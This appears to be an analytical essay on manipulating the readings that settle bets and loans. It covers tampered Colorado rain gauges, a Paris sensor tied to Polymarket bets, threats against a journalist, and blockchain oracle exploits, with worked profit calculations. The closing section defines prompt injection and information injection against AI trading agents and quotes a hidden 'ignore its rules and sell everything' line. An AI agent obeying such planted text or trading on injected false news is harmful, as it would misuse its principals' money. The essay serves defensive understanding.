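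Different people control the two sides of this condition. A weather service builds its stations for forecasting and air safety, and protects them as much as those uses require. An insurer or a betting site can then make a million-dollar payout depend on one of the readings without paying anything to protect the station.

### Rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas

The best-documented case involved a US government insurance programme for grassland. According to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Pasture, Rangeland, Forage Pilot Insurance Program* (2024), the policy relies on a rainfall index and doesn't measure production or loss. The index divides the country into squares a quarter of a degree (about 17 miles) across. ProAg (2025), an insurer that sells the policy, explains that each square's value comes from the four or more stations nearest its centre that report that day.

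The farmer chooses at least two two-month periods and a coverage level between 70 and 90 percent. At 80 percent, the policy pays if rainfall in a chosen period is less than 80 percent of the long-term average, even if the grass grew well. According to the Colorado Sun, a typical premium is about $200 for each $2,000 of possible payout. The farmer pays roughly half of that, and only at the end of the season, when a payout can cover it, so a dishonest policyholder needs very little money to start.

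An earlier fact sheet, the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Pasture, Rangeland, Forage Pilot Insurance Programs* (2007), called the result a composite that nobody can trace to a single point. This makes manipulation harder, though perhaps by less than one would expect. If four gauges counted equally and rainfall was normal, blocking one for the whole period would lower the average to 75 percent of normal, enough to trigger a policy with an 80 percent threshold. A 70 percent threshold would require blocking two. The real calculation is more complicated, and blocking a gauge during only some storms would lower the total by less, so anyone who wanted a reliable payout had reason to attack several.

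Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, took part in a scheme to tamper with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado. The conspirators covered gauges, plugged or tipped the parts that collect water, and cut wires. The Colorado Sun also lists damaged stations in Kansas.

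Cutting a gauge's wire attacks the channel that carries its readings. In these gauges, a small bucket tips each time it collects a hundredth of an inch of rain, and each tip sends a signal. If the wire is cut, the bucket can keep tipping while the record shows no rain. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the system interprets the missing signals. The index uses stations that report on the day, so a false zero lowers the rainfall figure, but the index may replace a station that visibly drops out with the next nearest one.

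By the end of June 2017 the conspirators had collected about $3 million. Months earlier, forecasters had noticed storms passing over stations that recorded no rain, and technicians had filed more than a dozen repair reports on the gauges. Jennifer Stark, who then ran the regional weather office, told The Colorado Sun that it hadn't occurred to her staff that people were responsible. Investigators at the Agriculture Department had seen warning signs in the insurance claims, but each agency had only its own evidence until the investigators contacted Stark's office in early 2017.

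Prosecutors indicted the two men in May 2023, almost six years after the period the case covered. Both pleaded guilty. The court sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six, and ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting liability beyond their guilty pleas.

Under the cost condition, a gain of $3 million against a bill of $6.6 million loses money on average only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 45 percent, leaving aside prison and the long delay. The farmers may well have thought the risk was lower. Mark Fox, a farmhand who helped with the tampering, alleged that it had gone on since at least 2010. His account of 2016 and 2017 matched the guilty pleas, but his claim about earlier years is weak evidence because he had extorted money from Esch and stood to gain from a whistleblower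 suit. Prosecutors looked at other years but ran into time limits.

Fox's case also shows how the risk of exposure grows with the number of instruments. Tampering with gauges across thousands of square miles takes helpers, any of whom can report the scheme. Fox demanded money for his silence, received part of it in several payments, and told the government anyway. He died before the settlement, and his estate received about $500,000.

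Investigators couldn't tell from the payouts alone who was guilty. Other farmers with policies in the same squares may have received money for the false drought without knowing that anyone had tampered with a gauge, and investigators had to take care not to accuse them.

### The Paris airport sensor

The suspected manipulation in Paris would have taken a few minutes and hardly any equipment. Polymarket offered daily contracts on the city's highest temperature and settled them using a single sensor belonging to Météo-France, the national weather service, at Charles de Gaulle airport. The reading jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and about 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Both spikes set the station's maximum for the day.

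In the second case, the recorded temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike.

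NPR and DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* give the following stakes and winnings for several traders who made money on those days. We can use these figures to estimate what each trader paid per dollar of payout.

| Date | Bet on the day's highest temperature | Stake | Reported result | Price per $1 of payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 21°C | $735 | won nearly $14,000 | about 5 cents |
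| 15 April | not 18°C | $119 | $21,398 profit | about half a cent |
| 15 April | 22°C | $500 | became over $3,000 | under 17 cents |

At half a cent, other traders must have considered a maximum of 18°C almost certain. Someone who could warm the sensor would have broken even on the $119 bet by succeeding once in about 180 attempts, before costs and penalties. With an even chance of success, the bet was worth about $10,600. The number of tokens other people would sell at that price limited the gain. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets combined, and each drew more than double the usual volume.

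Raising the reading probably cost very little. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor housing for a few minutes could raise the temperature by several degrees and leave no obvious trace. Analytics Insight's *Polymarket Faces Integrity Questions as Paris Weather Bets Deliver $37,000* reports that people can reach the station from a public roadside. The contract paid on the day's maximum temperature, so one short spike was enough, whereas an hourly average would have diluted it.

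Someone probably tampered with the sensor, but this has not been proven. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It based the complaint partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Such findings are better evidence than a strange graph, but the agency declined to elaborate. The jump appeared at only this station, which is also strong evidence against a natural cause, since a mass of warm air would normally have reached other stations too.

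Humidity is less helpful. Hallali said it plunged around the time of the second spike, but another forecaster, Paul Marquis, said it didn't change. They may have been talking about different evenings.

The method is unconfirmed. Users of online forums suggested a hair dryer or a lighter, but Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* calls the hair-dryer story an unverified rumour.

The bets don't identify a culprit either. The trader who won $21,398 had staked about 20 times their usual amount and later deleted the account, which looks suspicious. But anyone following the live data could have bought after the temperature jumped and before the price adjusted. The purchase at under 17 cents might have been such a trade, or an ordinary wager from earlier in the day.

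CNN (2026) reported in April that an investigation was under way and the exact cause was unconfirmed. The April reports name no suspect, and the airport police declined to comment. France ordered a complete block on Polymarket in July. Lellouche (2026), in *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*, presents the block as a measure against illegal betting, not as a result of the sensor case.

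From 19 April, Polymarket settled Paris contracts on a different sensor, at Le Bourget, another airport near the city, but a single instrument still decides the outcome. Mealha adds that Polymarket neither cancelled the disputed contracts nor refunded the losing side.

The false reading put others at risk besides the losing bettors. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's temperature and wind readings for take-offs and landings. Hallali noticed the anomaly quickly because his firm monitors the station for clients with parametric insurance tied to it. The false reading could have triggered their contracts as well.

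### Pressure on people who report facts

Sometimes the proxy that settles a bet is a news report rather than a sensor reading. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Beit Shemesh. He considered the report minor, but Polymarket users had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted. Users who had bet "No" stood to win if Fabian changed "missile" to "interceptor fragments".

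Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, describes what followed. He received polite emails asking him to correct the report. Someone circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted. The forgery was an attack on the channel, since it could have misled people about his reporting even if he changed nothing. Another journalist was offered a share of the winnings by an acquaintance for persuading Fabian to change the report. Then a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian death threats that included details about his family, and wrote that the report would cost him and others $900,000.

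Fabian told The Washington Post, in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the threats had frightened him enough that he considered revising the report. He left it unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved, which supports his description of the harassment.

A request for a correction becomes manipulation when the person wants the wording changed whether or not the change is accurate. The first email to Fabian claimed that the city and the ambulance service had already corrected their own reports, which a careful reporter would have wanted to know if it were true. Fabian could hardly have told from that email whether the request was manipulative, and he answered it in good faith.

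The cost condition seems unlikely to hold in a case like this. Changing a few words costs nothing in materials, and the sums at stake can be many times a journalist's salary. Fabian's refusal was mostly what protected the market, and he worries that other reporters might accept a share of the winnings. The same worry applies to anyone whose decision settles a contract, including the token holders who vote on disputed results.

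Someone at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, may have done what Fabian refused to do. Polymarket used ISW's map of the front lines in Ukraine to settle a $1.3 million market on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. The map briefly showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened, which disappeared after the market paid out. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the highest returns at 33,000 percent.

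The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, but doesn't mention betting. The timing is unclear because 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places the false advance before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington, well before the night ISW describes.

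ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. This doesn't show that he made the edit for money, and Responsible Statecraft reports no bet or payment connecting the editor to the market. The false edit is established, but the financial motive remains a strong suspicion.

Some traders also point to an ISW map from October that showed Russian forces holding a railway in Kupiansk, an advance that two rival maps didn't show. That is much weaker evidence, because honest analysts often disagree about a front line.

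ISW now marks its map while staff are editing it and adds another note when the day's changes are final. A market that waited for the final note would avoid settling on an unfinished map, but someone who got a false advance into the finished version could still manipulate it. ISW did not offer its maps for settling markets, and it told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects to the use of our maps for such purposes".

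### Paying for a real change

The definition of manipulation includes changing the quantity a reading measures, which makes some cases difficult. A writer for InGame investigated a betting market on a US song chart and concluded that somebody was artificially boosting streams. Two songs had surged only in the United States, and one Polymarket account held more than 100,000 shares in one of the artists and 20,000 in the other. If the writer is right, the number of plays rose and the streaming service may have counted every one correctly, but the songs hadn't become more popular with listeners.

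*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* uses the term "source manipulation" for changing a physical quantity before it is measured, so that untampered instruments accurately report the altered value. A landowner who dries a plot before a carbon inspection is doing this. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines the same kind of scheme, in which a trader buys or sells an asset to move the price on which a bet will settle. In each case the proxy changes without a change in the target, which produces a false trigger, so calling it manipulation seems right.

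Arson is harder to classify. In August 2026, nine Democratic senators warned the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, that contracts on wildfires could encourage people to start them, according to *Des sénateurs démocrates s'inquiètent des paris sur les incendies de forêt* (Carter, 2026). The warning was about what might happen, not a reported case. If someone did start a fire to win such a bet, the fire would be real, the satellites would report it correctly, and the bet would pay the people it should. By the standard of *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, nothing would have gone wrong with the settlement.

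It would be odd to exclude the arsonist, who changed the measured fact in order to collect. But a definition broad enough to include arson also covers people who have done nothing wrong. A landowner who plants cover crops to earn carbon credits deliberately changes what the instrument measures in order to be paid, and the buyer hoped for that change. The definition should therefore cover only changes that the arrangement wasn't meant to reward. Carbon buyers mean to reward cover crops but not drying, and a market that forecasts wildfires isn't meant to reward lighting them. People will sometimes disagree about what an arrangement was for, and they can't settle the question from the data.

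The distinction also affects which safeguards work. Better sensors can expose a dried plot, and a comparison across countries can expose fake streams, but more sensors would only confirm the arsonist's fire. The remaining options against arson are to reduce the possible winnings, raise the expected penalty, or not offer the contract.

The CFTC has proposed the last of these for some sports bets. Its draft rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), published in June, would generally permit contracts on final scores. It would prohibit contracts on a single pitch or foul, on injuries and on officiating decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the risk of manipulation among the factors the CFTC would weigh. The proposal roughly separates outcomes by how hard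 they are to manipulate. A pitcher can easily throw one bad ball on purpose, but fixing a final score is harder and may take several players.

A wildfire is also cheap to cause, since it takes only one person. Wars are usually more expensive to influence, but the journalist Taylor Lorenz told Responsible Statecraft that a bettor could pay someone to escalate a conflict. The cost condition includes only what the attacker pays. Someone who burns down a town to win $50,000 doesn't pay for the damage unless a court makes them, so a contract can make a very destructive act profitable even when the prize is small.

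## Manipulating the price feeds of blockchain lending and trading

Whoever warmed the Paris sensor could win only what other traders had bet on the weather. A blockchain lending program, by contrast, may hold millions of dollars that anyone with enough collateral can borrow. The price used to calculate how much collateral is enough sometimes comes from a market that a few dollars can move.

Attackers have corrupted such prices in three ways. Some trade in a thin market until its price jumps, then wait for an accurate oracle to report it. Others use a flash loan, a loan without collateral taken and repaid within one blockchain transaction, to distort a price that the lending program reads at that instant. A third group forges the price report, or gets a false one authorised, without manipulating the market itself.

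### What a million dollars does to a price

Much blockchain trading takes place in pools. A pool holds reserves of two assets, and anyone may swap one for the other at a rate set by a formula. In a constant-product pool, swaps change the reserves x and y but keep their product xy fixed. If x is the number of tokens and y is the number of dollars, the price of a token is y/x dollars, so buying tokens from the pool raises their price.

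Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so a token costs $1. An attacker pays in another $1,000,000. The dollar reserve doubles to $2,000,000, so the token reserve has to halve to 500,000. The attacker receives 500,000 tokens at an average cost of $2, and the pool's price is now $2,000,000 / 500,000 = $4.

A lending program that takes its price from this pool values the attacker's tokens at $2 million. If the program lends up to 80 percent of the collateral's value, the attacker can borrow $1.6 million and abandon the tokens. After repaying the original $1 million, the attacker keeps $600,000.

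This calculation leaves out the pool's trading fee and any fee on the borrowed million, which would reduce the profit. It also assumes that the lending program accepts the whole deposit at the current price, that it has $1.6 million to lend, and that nobody else trades in the meantime. The assumptions about the lending program matter most, because a cap on borrowing against this token could make the attack unprofitable.

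The lenders lose more than the attacker gains. If the tokens still trade at $1 elsewhere, the lenders hold $500,000 of collateral against a debt of $1.6 million, so they lose $1.1 million. The $500,000 difference between their loss and the attacker's gain goes to arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They buy 500,000 tokens elsewhere for $500,000 and sell them to the pool for $1 million, which brings the pool's price back to $1.

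The attack is profitable only above a certain size. Spending s dollars in a pool that holds y dollars multiplies the pool's dollar reserve by m = 1 + s/y and the price by m². The tokens the attacker bought then have a reported value of m × s. With an 80 percent loan limit, the profit is s(0.8m − 1), which is positive only if m exceeds 1.25. In the example, the attacker has to spend more than $250,000.

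In a pool ten times as large, $1 million would raise the price to only $1.21, and the attacker could borrow $880,000. Spending $3 million in the original pool would raise the price to $16 and leave a profit of $6.6 million, if the lender had that much to lose. Profit grows faster than the outlay, so even brief access to a very large sum is very useful to an attacker.

### Flash loans and the price at one instant

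A blockchain carries out either every step of a transaction or none of them. If a borrower can't repay a flash loan by the end of the transaction, the network cancels everything, including the loan, so the lender can safely offer huge sums to strangers. Traders use these loans for ordinary purposes such as arbitrage. An attacker who borrows this way gets capital, and doing everything in one transaction gives some protection, because no arbitrageur can trade between the steps and push the price back down.

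Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) examined two early attacks and found returns on investment above 500,000 percent. An attacker's own investment can be tiny when somebody else supplies the capital, so the profit in dollars is a better measure of the damage than the percentage return.

The attack on Makina Finance on 20 January 2026 followed this pattern. According to Clawditor's *Makina Finance*, the attacker took a flash loan of $280 million in USDC, a token designed to stay at one dollar, and put it into a pool of USDC and Makina's own dollar token, DUSD. Makina valued holdings using the current ratio of the two tokens in the pool, so the imbalance pushed its valuation of DUSD far above a dollar. The attacker withdrew assets at the inflated valuation, repaid the loan and kept about $4.13 million.

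The loan was nearly 70 times the profit. The pool was on Curve, an exchange whose formula for dollar tokens keeps their price closer to a dollar than a constant-product pool would, so moving the price far takes a very large trade. Clawditor mentions no recovery. Its account is unsigned and its identification of the loan's source is a guess, so the exact steps are less certain than the general method.

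An oracle that copies the pool's price in a separate transaction would stop this use of a flash loan, because the borrower has to repay before the oracle reads the price. Attackers can still try to manipulate the price with their own money. OtterSec's *The $200m bluff* describes trading just before the oracle updates, or flooding the pool with transactions so that arbitrageurs can't correct the price in time. In its example, a swap of $998,500 raises the reported value of a share in a small pool from $300 to over $100,000.

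### Thin markets and accurate oracles

Attackers who use their own money have to keep the price up until the oracle reads it. But they don't have to buy their collateral in the market they distort, which can make the attack much cheaper.

Suppose the oracle reads a pool of only 1,000 tokens and $1,000. Spending $1,000 there still raises the price to $4. If the attacker already holds 500,000 tokens that cost $1 each elsewhere, they can borrow the same $1.6 million as before. The total outlay is $501,000, so the profit is $1,099,000. The cost of moving the reading, C in the cost condition, is only $1,000 of that outlay, and the rest is collateral.

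The best-known case is Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take opposite sides of a large futures position in Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the oracle's prices, and the price rose more than tenfold within an hour. Mango counted one account's paper profit as collateral, which let Eisenberg withdraw about $110 million in other assets. The other account had an equally large loss, which he had no reason to cover.

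Eisenberg returned about $67 million after a vote by Mango's token holders, and maintained that the trades were legal. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that Eisenberg had made a false representation to Mango.

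The attacker who drained the YieldBlox lending pool on 22 February 2026 needed about $5 to move a token's price, compared with the millions of dollars Eisenberg needed to move MNGO. The pool ran on Blend, a lending platform on the Stellar blockchain, and accepted USTRY, a token backed by US Treasury debt and worth about $1.05. Its oracle, Reflector, averaged recent trade prices on Stellar's exchange, weighted by trade size. Hardly anyone traded USTRY there. *The YieldBlox $10M Oracle Poisoning*, by the pseudonymous blogger ohmygod, puts the volume at less than a dollar an hour and adds that the only market maker had just withdrawn.

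The attacker offered USTRY for sale at far above its value from one account and used another to buy 0.05 of a token. Because this was the only trade, weighting by volume gave no protection, and Reflector reported a price of about $106. Ohmygod gives the asking price as roughly $501, but 0.05 of a token would then have cost $25. A price of $106 fits the $5 figure better. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the money went from one of the attacker's accounts to the other.

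The attacker then deposited 13,003 USTRY, worth less than $14,000, and borrowed a little over $1 million. Next, the attacker deposited another 140,000 tokens and borrowed about 61 million XLM, Stellar's own currency. The pool lost $10.97 million and was left with collateral worth about $160,000. Stellar's validators, who confirm transactions, froze about $7.2 million of the XLM. According to Rekt's *Blockchain Security Brief*, the attacker was offered a bounty but continued to move and launder the rest.

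At Nostra, a lender on the Starknet network, the attacker created the thin market. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), which relies on reconstructions by the security firm BlockSec and an independent researcher, the attacker opened a new pool for Nostra's token, NSTR, in September 2026. The attacker supplied the pool with about 1.5 SolvBTC, a token tied to bitcoin, at a price away from NSTR's normal trading price. GeckoTerminal, a site that tracks pool prices, appears to have picked up the pool. A small purchase then raised NSTR's price there from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.

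The oracle, Pragma, combined this quote with a sound one. Averaging a price of half a cent with one of $99 gives about $49.50, so the good source only halved the error. The independent researcher calculated that the final rate was about 8,306 times too high and that the collateral was really worth about $421. Multiplying those figures gives $3.5 million, the size of the loan. Lenders normally lend less than the collateral's reported value, so the collateral was probably worth somewhat more than $421, though still a trivial amount.

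Nostra confirmed the $3.5 million loss. All the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000 that morning, so one borrower had received more than six times that amount. Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk. Nostra had also paused borrowing against two other tokens in March 2025, when its oracle overvalued them about threefold. By 23 September, the lending market was still paused, Nostra had published no post-mortem, and Rekt reported no recovered funds.

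The attacker had been buying NSTR since March, months before the new pool existed, and those purchases would not have stood out. The price would have given a clearer signal, but an alarm on it would have had to respond quickly, because the accurate quote and the false one arrived less than 11 minutes apart.

### False reports that the software accepted

An attacker who forges a price report doesn't have to trade in any market, so the reported price can be as wrong as the attacker likes, even for an asset as heavily traded as bitcoin. On 15 July 2026, an attacker attacked Ostium this way. Ostium is an exchange for perpetual contracts, which are bets on a price with no expiry date. It pays winning traders from a vault funded by customers called liquidity providers.

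According to Ostium's post-mortem, as summarised in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), the attacker got into computers that Ostium runs outside the blockchain and used them to submit false bitcoin prices. Halborn, a security firm, explains that the attacker opened a position at a fake price of $5,000 and closed it at the real price of about $60,000. A test with 100 USDC made a profit of nearly 900 USDC. The attacker repeated the trade with much larger sums and took 23.75 million USDC before Ostium's monitoring blocked further withdrawals.

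The design of Ostium's smart contracts left them highly vulnerable to false prices, although Ostium found no evidence of a flaw and the code as written may not have had one. According to Galaxy's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door*, the contract checked who had signed a price report but not whether the price was accurate. The attacker had an authorised signing key and access to an authorised delivery route, so a bitcoin price of $5,000 passed every check.

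SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) traces the stolen money to Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where funds came from. Traders kept their collateral because Ostium held it in separate contracts, so the loss fell on the liquidity providers. Trading resumed on 23 July, and a week later Ostium was still finalising a plan to compensate the liquidity providers.

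Five days before the Ostium attack, an attacker robbed Bonzo Lend, a lending protocol on the Hedera network, without stealing a key. According to Bonzo's incident report, as described in The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), the attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth a few dollars, at 8:40 p.m. US Eastern time. At 8:51, they submitted a SAUCE price about 12 orders of magnitude too high. Every update needs a cryptographic signature from the oracle provider, Supra, but a flaw in Supra's verifier let this one through with a signature made entirely of zeros.

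Within seconds, the attacker had borrowed about $9.05 million. A genuine update corrected the price at 9:36, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes later. In the meantime, a second person had borrowed about $1 million. They then identified themselves as a "white hat", a hacker who means to protect the funds, and promised to return the money.

QuillAudits points out that Bonzo had two oracles for USDC and for Hedera's currency, HBAR, but not for SAUCE or wrapped HBAR. Most of the loan was in USDC, but the second USDC oracle did not help because the false price was for the collateral. Supra fixed the verifier, and Bonzo said it would reimburse users with help from the Hedera Foundation, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack*.

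Hydration, an exchange and lender in the Polkadot group of blockchains, lost about $2.23 million in December 2026. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes a forged update to a price feed from Wormhole, a service that carries data between blockchains. According to EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026), Hydration blamed Frontier, software that lets its network run programs written for Ethereum. Both accounts can be right if a flaw in Frontier let the forged update through.

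Antipov (2026) writes in *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги* that the false report put the price of one unit of an asset called SPY at $2 billion. But Hydration also limited withdrawals, which trapped about $4.91 million of the borrowed money. Hydration used these funds to repay the fraudulent loans. If that sum doesn't overlap with the $2.23 million, the attacker borrowed about $7.1 million and got away with less than a third of it. Hydration also offered the attacker 160 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to return most of the rest. A white-hat hacker returned some money, but Hydration didn't disclose how much.

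| Case | Weakness | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango, 2022 | Counted paper profit at a price one trader had driven up | about $110 million | about $67 million returned |
| Makina, 2026 | Used one pool's price at one instant | $4.13 million | none reported |
| YieldBlox, 2026 | Oracle averaged trades in a market with almost none | $10.97 million | about $7.2 million frozen |
| Nostra, 2026 | Oracle used a quote from the attacker's pool | $3.5 million | none reported by 23 September |
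| Ostium, 2026 | Accepted any price with the right credentials | $23.75 million | compensation plan pending on 30 July |
| Bonzo, 2026 | Verifier accepted a signature of zeros | $9.05 million | reimbursement promised |
| Hydration, 2026 | Software flaw let a false price through | $2.23 million | $4.91 million held back, plus a partial return |

### Why the totals disagree

The six cases from 2026 add up to $53.6 million, but the total for oracle attacks depends on which cases count. False reports account for $35 million, from Ostium, Bonzo and Hydration, and distorted markets account for the other $18.6 million. Ostium makes up 44 percent of the combined total. Halborn calls it oracle manipulation, but it could equally be classed as credential theft because the reported cause was a compromised key.

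Lists of oracle attacks vary in the same way. Ohmygod adds three other incidents from 2026 with combined losses of $31.7 million. Truebit accounts for $26.2 million of that, lost when an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in the software's price handling. Including Truebit is reasonable if "oracle attack" means any attack that produces a wrong price, but exploiting an arithmetic error has little in common with buying a token in an empty market.

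Sources can give the same event different labels and amounts. White's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* lists a $3.7 million "oracle manipulation attack" on the lender Moonwell in November 2025. AMBCrypto's *Chainlink oracle glitch costs Moonwell $1M as DeFi suffers another exploit* describes what appears to be the same event as a $1 million malfunction. The smaller figure may be the attacker's profit and the larger one the unpaid debt, which can be much greater, as in the pool example. The $8.7 million loss in White's headline came from a different kind of incident, in which someone drove up the price of the illiquid token MAMO and borrowed against it.

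Loss figures also depend on what is subtracted. Bonzo excluded the white hat's $1 million from its $9.05 million figure, although the white hat had borrowed it at the same false price. For YieldBlox, Bankless' *Lending Market 'Blend' Suffers $10M+ Exploit* gives a loss of about $10.8 million, which is close to the $10.97 million minus the real value of the collateral. Frozen funds also make losses hard to calculate, because lenders may or may not get them back.

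All these sums are small compared with total losses. The security firm Immunefi counted 207 incidents and about $972 million in losses across the cryptocurrency industry in the first half of 2026, according to The Block. The Makina and YieldBlox losses together make up 1.6 percent of that. There were other price attacks in those months, so the true share from such attacks is higher, but other kinds of theft clearly cost more.

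### Have attackers moved on to other flaws?

Tim Hall and Remo Stieger's study of flash-loan attacks, published in the Journal of Financial Crime, suggests that price manipulation is becoming less important. They scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains between February 2020 and July 2024 and identified 72 flash-loan attacks, with losses of $1.211 billion (summarised in Chowdhary, 2026, *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*). That was 18.4 percent of the $6.568 billion lost in all 254 successful attacks they found on decentralised finance.

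Hall and Stieger sorted the flash-loan attacks into 14 types and two broad groups. Attacks in the first group manipulate a price feed, and those in the second exploit a flaw in a program's logic, such as a function that lets a borrower give away collateral without checking whether the remaining collateral covers the loan. Logic flaws accounted for 28 percent of losses up to January 2022 and 55 percent from then until July 2024.

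These percentages are shares of the money lost, though, and a few attacks of $10 million or more caused over 88 percent of the losses. The largest took $197 million, and a single attack on a voting system took $181 million. The amounts match the attacks on Euler Finance in March 2023 and Beanstalk in April 2022, both in the later period. If the study classes both as logic attacks, as seems likely, the shift depends heavily on them. Without those two, logic flaws could account for at most 35 percent of later losses, not far above the earlier 28 percent, even if all the losses in the study fell in the later period.

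The study therefore shows that logic flaws cost more than price manipulation in the later period, but it's weaker evidence that attackers in general changed their methods. Counting the attacks in each group would test that better. The sample also excludes attackers who didn't use a flash loan. Rekt found no flash loan in the Nostra attack, and the reconstructions of YieldBlox, Ostium and Bonzo don't involve one either. Even if flash-loan attackers stopped manipulating price feeds, a lender whose feed can be moved by a $5 trade would be no safer.

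Hall and Stieger call flash-loan attacks a significant threat "but not existential". Only one six-month period had losses above 0.5 percent of the money borrowed through flash loans. That ratio is a sensible measure of whether flash loans are worth having, but it's less useful to lenders, because the volume of harmless loans doesn't reduce the damage when an attack empties their pool.

### Accurate reports of manipulated prices

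Companies that run oracles have argued that a manipulated market isn't their failure. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* gives the example of an asset that would normally trade at $100. If someone drives the market price up to $200 and the oracle reports $200, the market has failed. The oracle has failed if it reports $70 while the market price is still $100. The article maintains that reporting a manipulated market-wide price is "what oracles are designed to do".

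Chainlink sells price feeds and so has an interest in this distinction, but its definition of oracle failure includes poor market coverage, even when the oracle copies prices correctly. An example is an oracle that reads three small exchanges and ignores the two that handle 85 percent of trading. By that standard, the price of Nostra's token was an oracle failure, because a new pool with hardly any trading had as much influence as the ordinary market. Mango was market manipulation, because Eisenberg moved the price on the exchanges where people traded MNGO.

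YieldBlox is harder to classify. Reflector correctly reported a real trade, and there was almost no other trading on Stellar. Better coverage within that market wouldn't have helped, but refusing to give a price would have. Whether an oracle should refuse depends on what its operators have promised users.

A separate problem for the lender is that the $4 price, though correct for the next token anyone buys, greatly overstates what 500,000 tokens would fetch. Suppose the lender sells the attacker's 500,000 tokens back to the pool immediately, while the price is still $4. The token reserve returns to 1,000,000 and the dollar reserve falls to $1,000,000, so the sale brings in $1 million. The lender had valued the tokens at $2 million and lent $1.6 million against them, so its shortfall is $600,000, exactly the attacker's profit.

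This mismatch is basis risk. It exists even without an attack, and an attacker deliberately makes it worse. At the original price of $1, the lending program would value 500,000 tokens at $500,000 and lend $400,000 against them, but selling them all to the original pool would bring in only $333,333. The reported price is a proxy for the money the lenders could recover, and it becomes less accurate as the collateral grows relative to the market.

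So an accurately reported but manipulated price is both a basis failure and trigger manipulation. It's also an oracle failure if the oracle was supposed to deliver something better than the latest trade, such as a market-wide price. The forged reports at Ostium, Bonzo and Hydration are different. At Ostium, for example, a true bitcoin price would have been a good basis for the contracts, and the forgery didn't require any change in the bitcoin market.

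A lender can reduce the basis problem without a new oracle by valuing collateral at what selling it would bring in. In the example, it would value the tokens at $1 million and lend $800,000, and the attacker would lose $200,000. But this works only if the market is as deep as it looks. An attacker could add money to the pool before borrowing and withdraw it afterwards, so the lender would need to know how long the money had been there.

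The distinction also matters in court. The wire fraud charge against Eisenberg required a false representation, but he had traded at real prices on real exchanges. Someone who submits a bitcoin price of $5,000 under another party's signature has plainly made a false statement. Laws against market manipulation fit Eisenberg's method better, because they can apply to genuine trades made to create an artificial price. The jury convicted him under those laws, but the ruling on venue left open whether the convictions would have survived on their merits.

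## AI agents that act on news and data feeds

Ostium's software at least checked who had signed the price of bitcoin. An AI agent that trades on news often has no equivalent check, because anyone can post a headline and the agent's instructions are to treat headlines as evidence. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The hackers needed an account that people trusted, but a post from an unknown account may be enough to fool an agent built on a language model.

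### False evidence and hidden instructions

Someone who can put text in front of an agent can attack it in two ways. In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in the content, such as a line on a web page telling the agent to ignore its rules and sell everything. In *information injection*, the attacker places false but ordinary-looking content in a feed that the agent treats as evidence, such as a report that police arrested a company's chief executive overnight. Information injection works when the agent follows its rules, whereas prompt injection works only if the agent breaks them.

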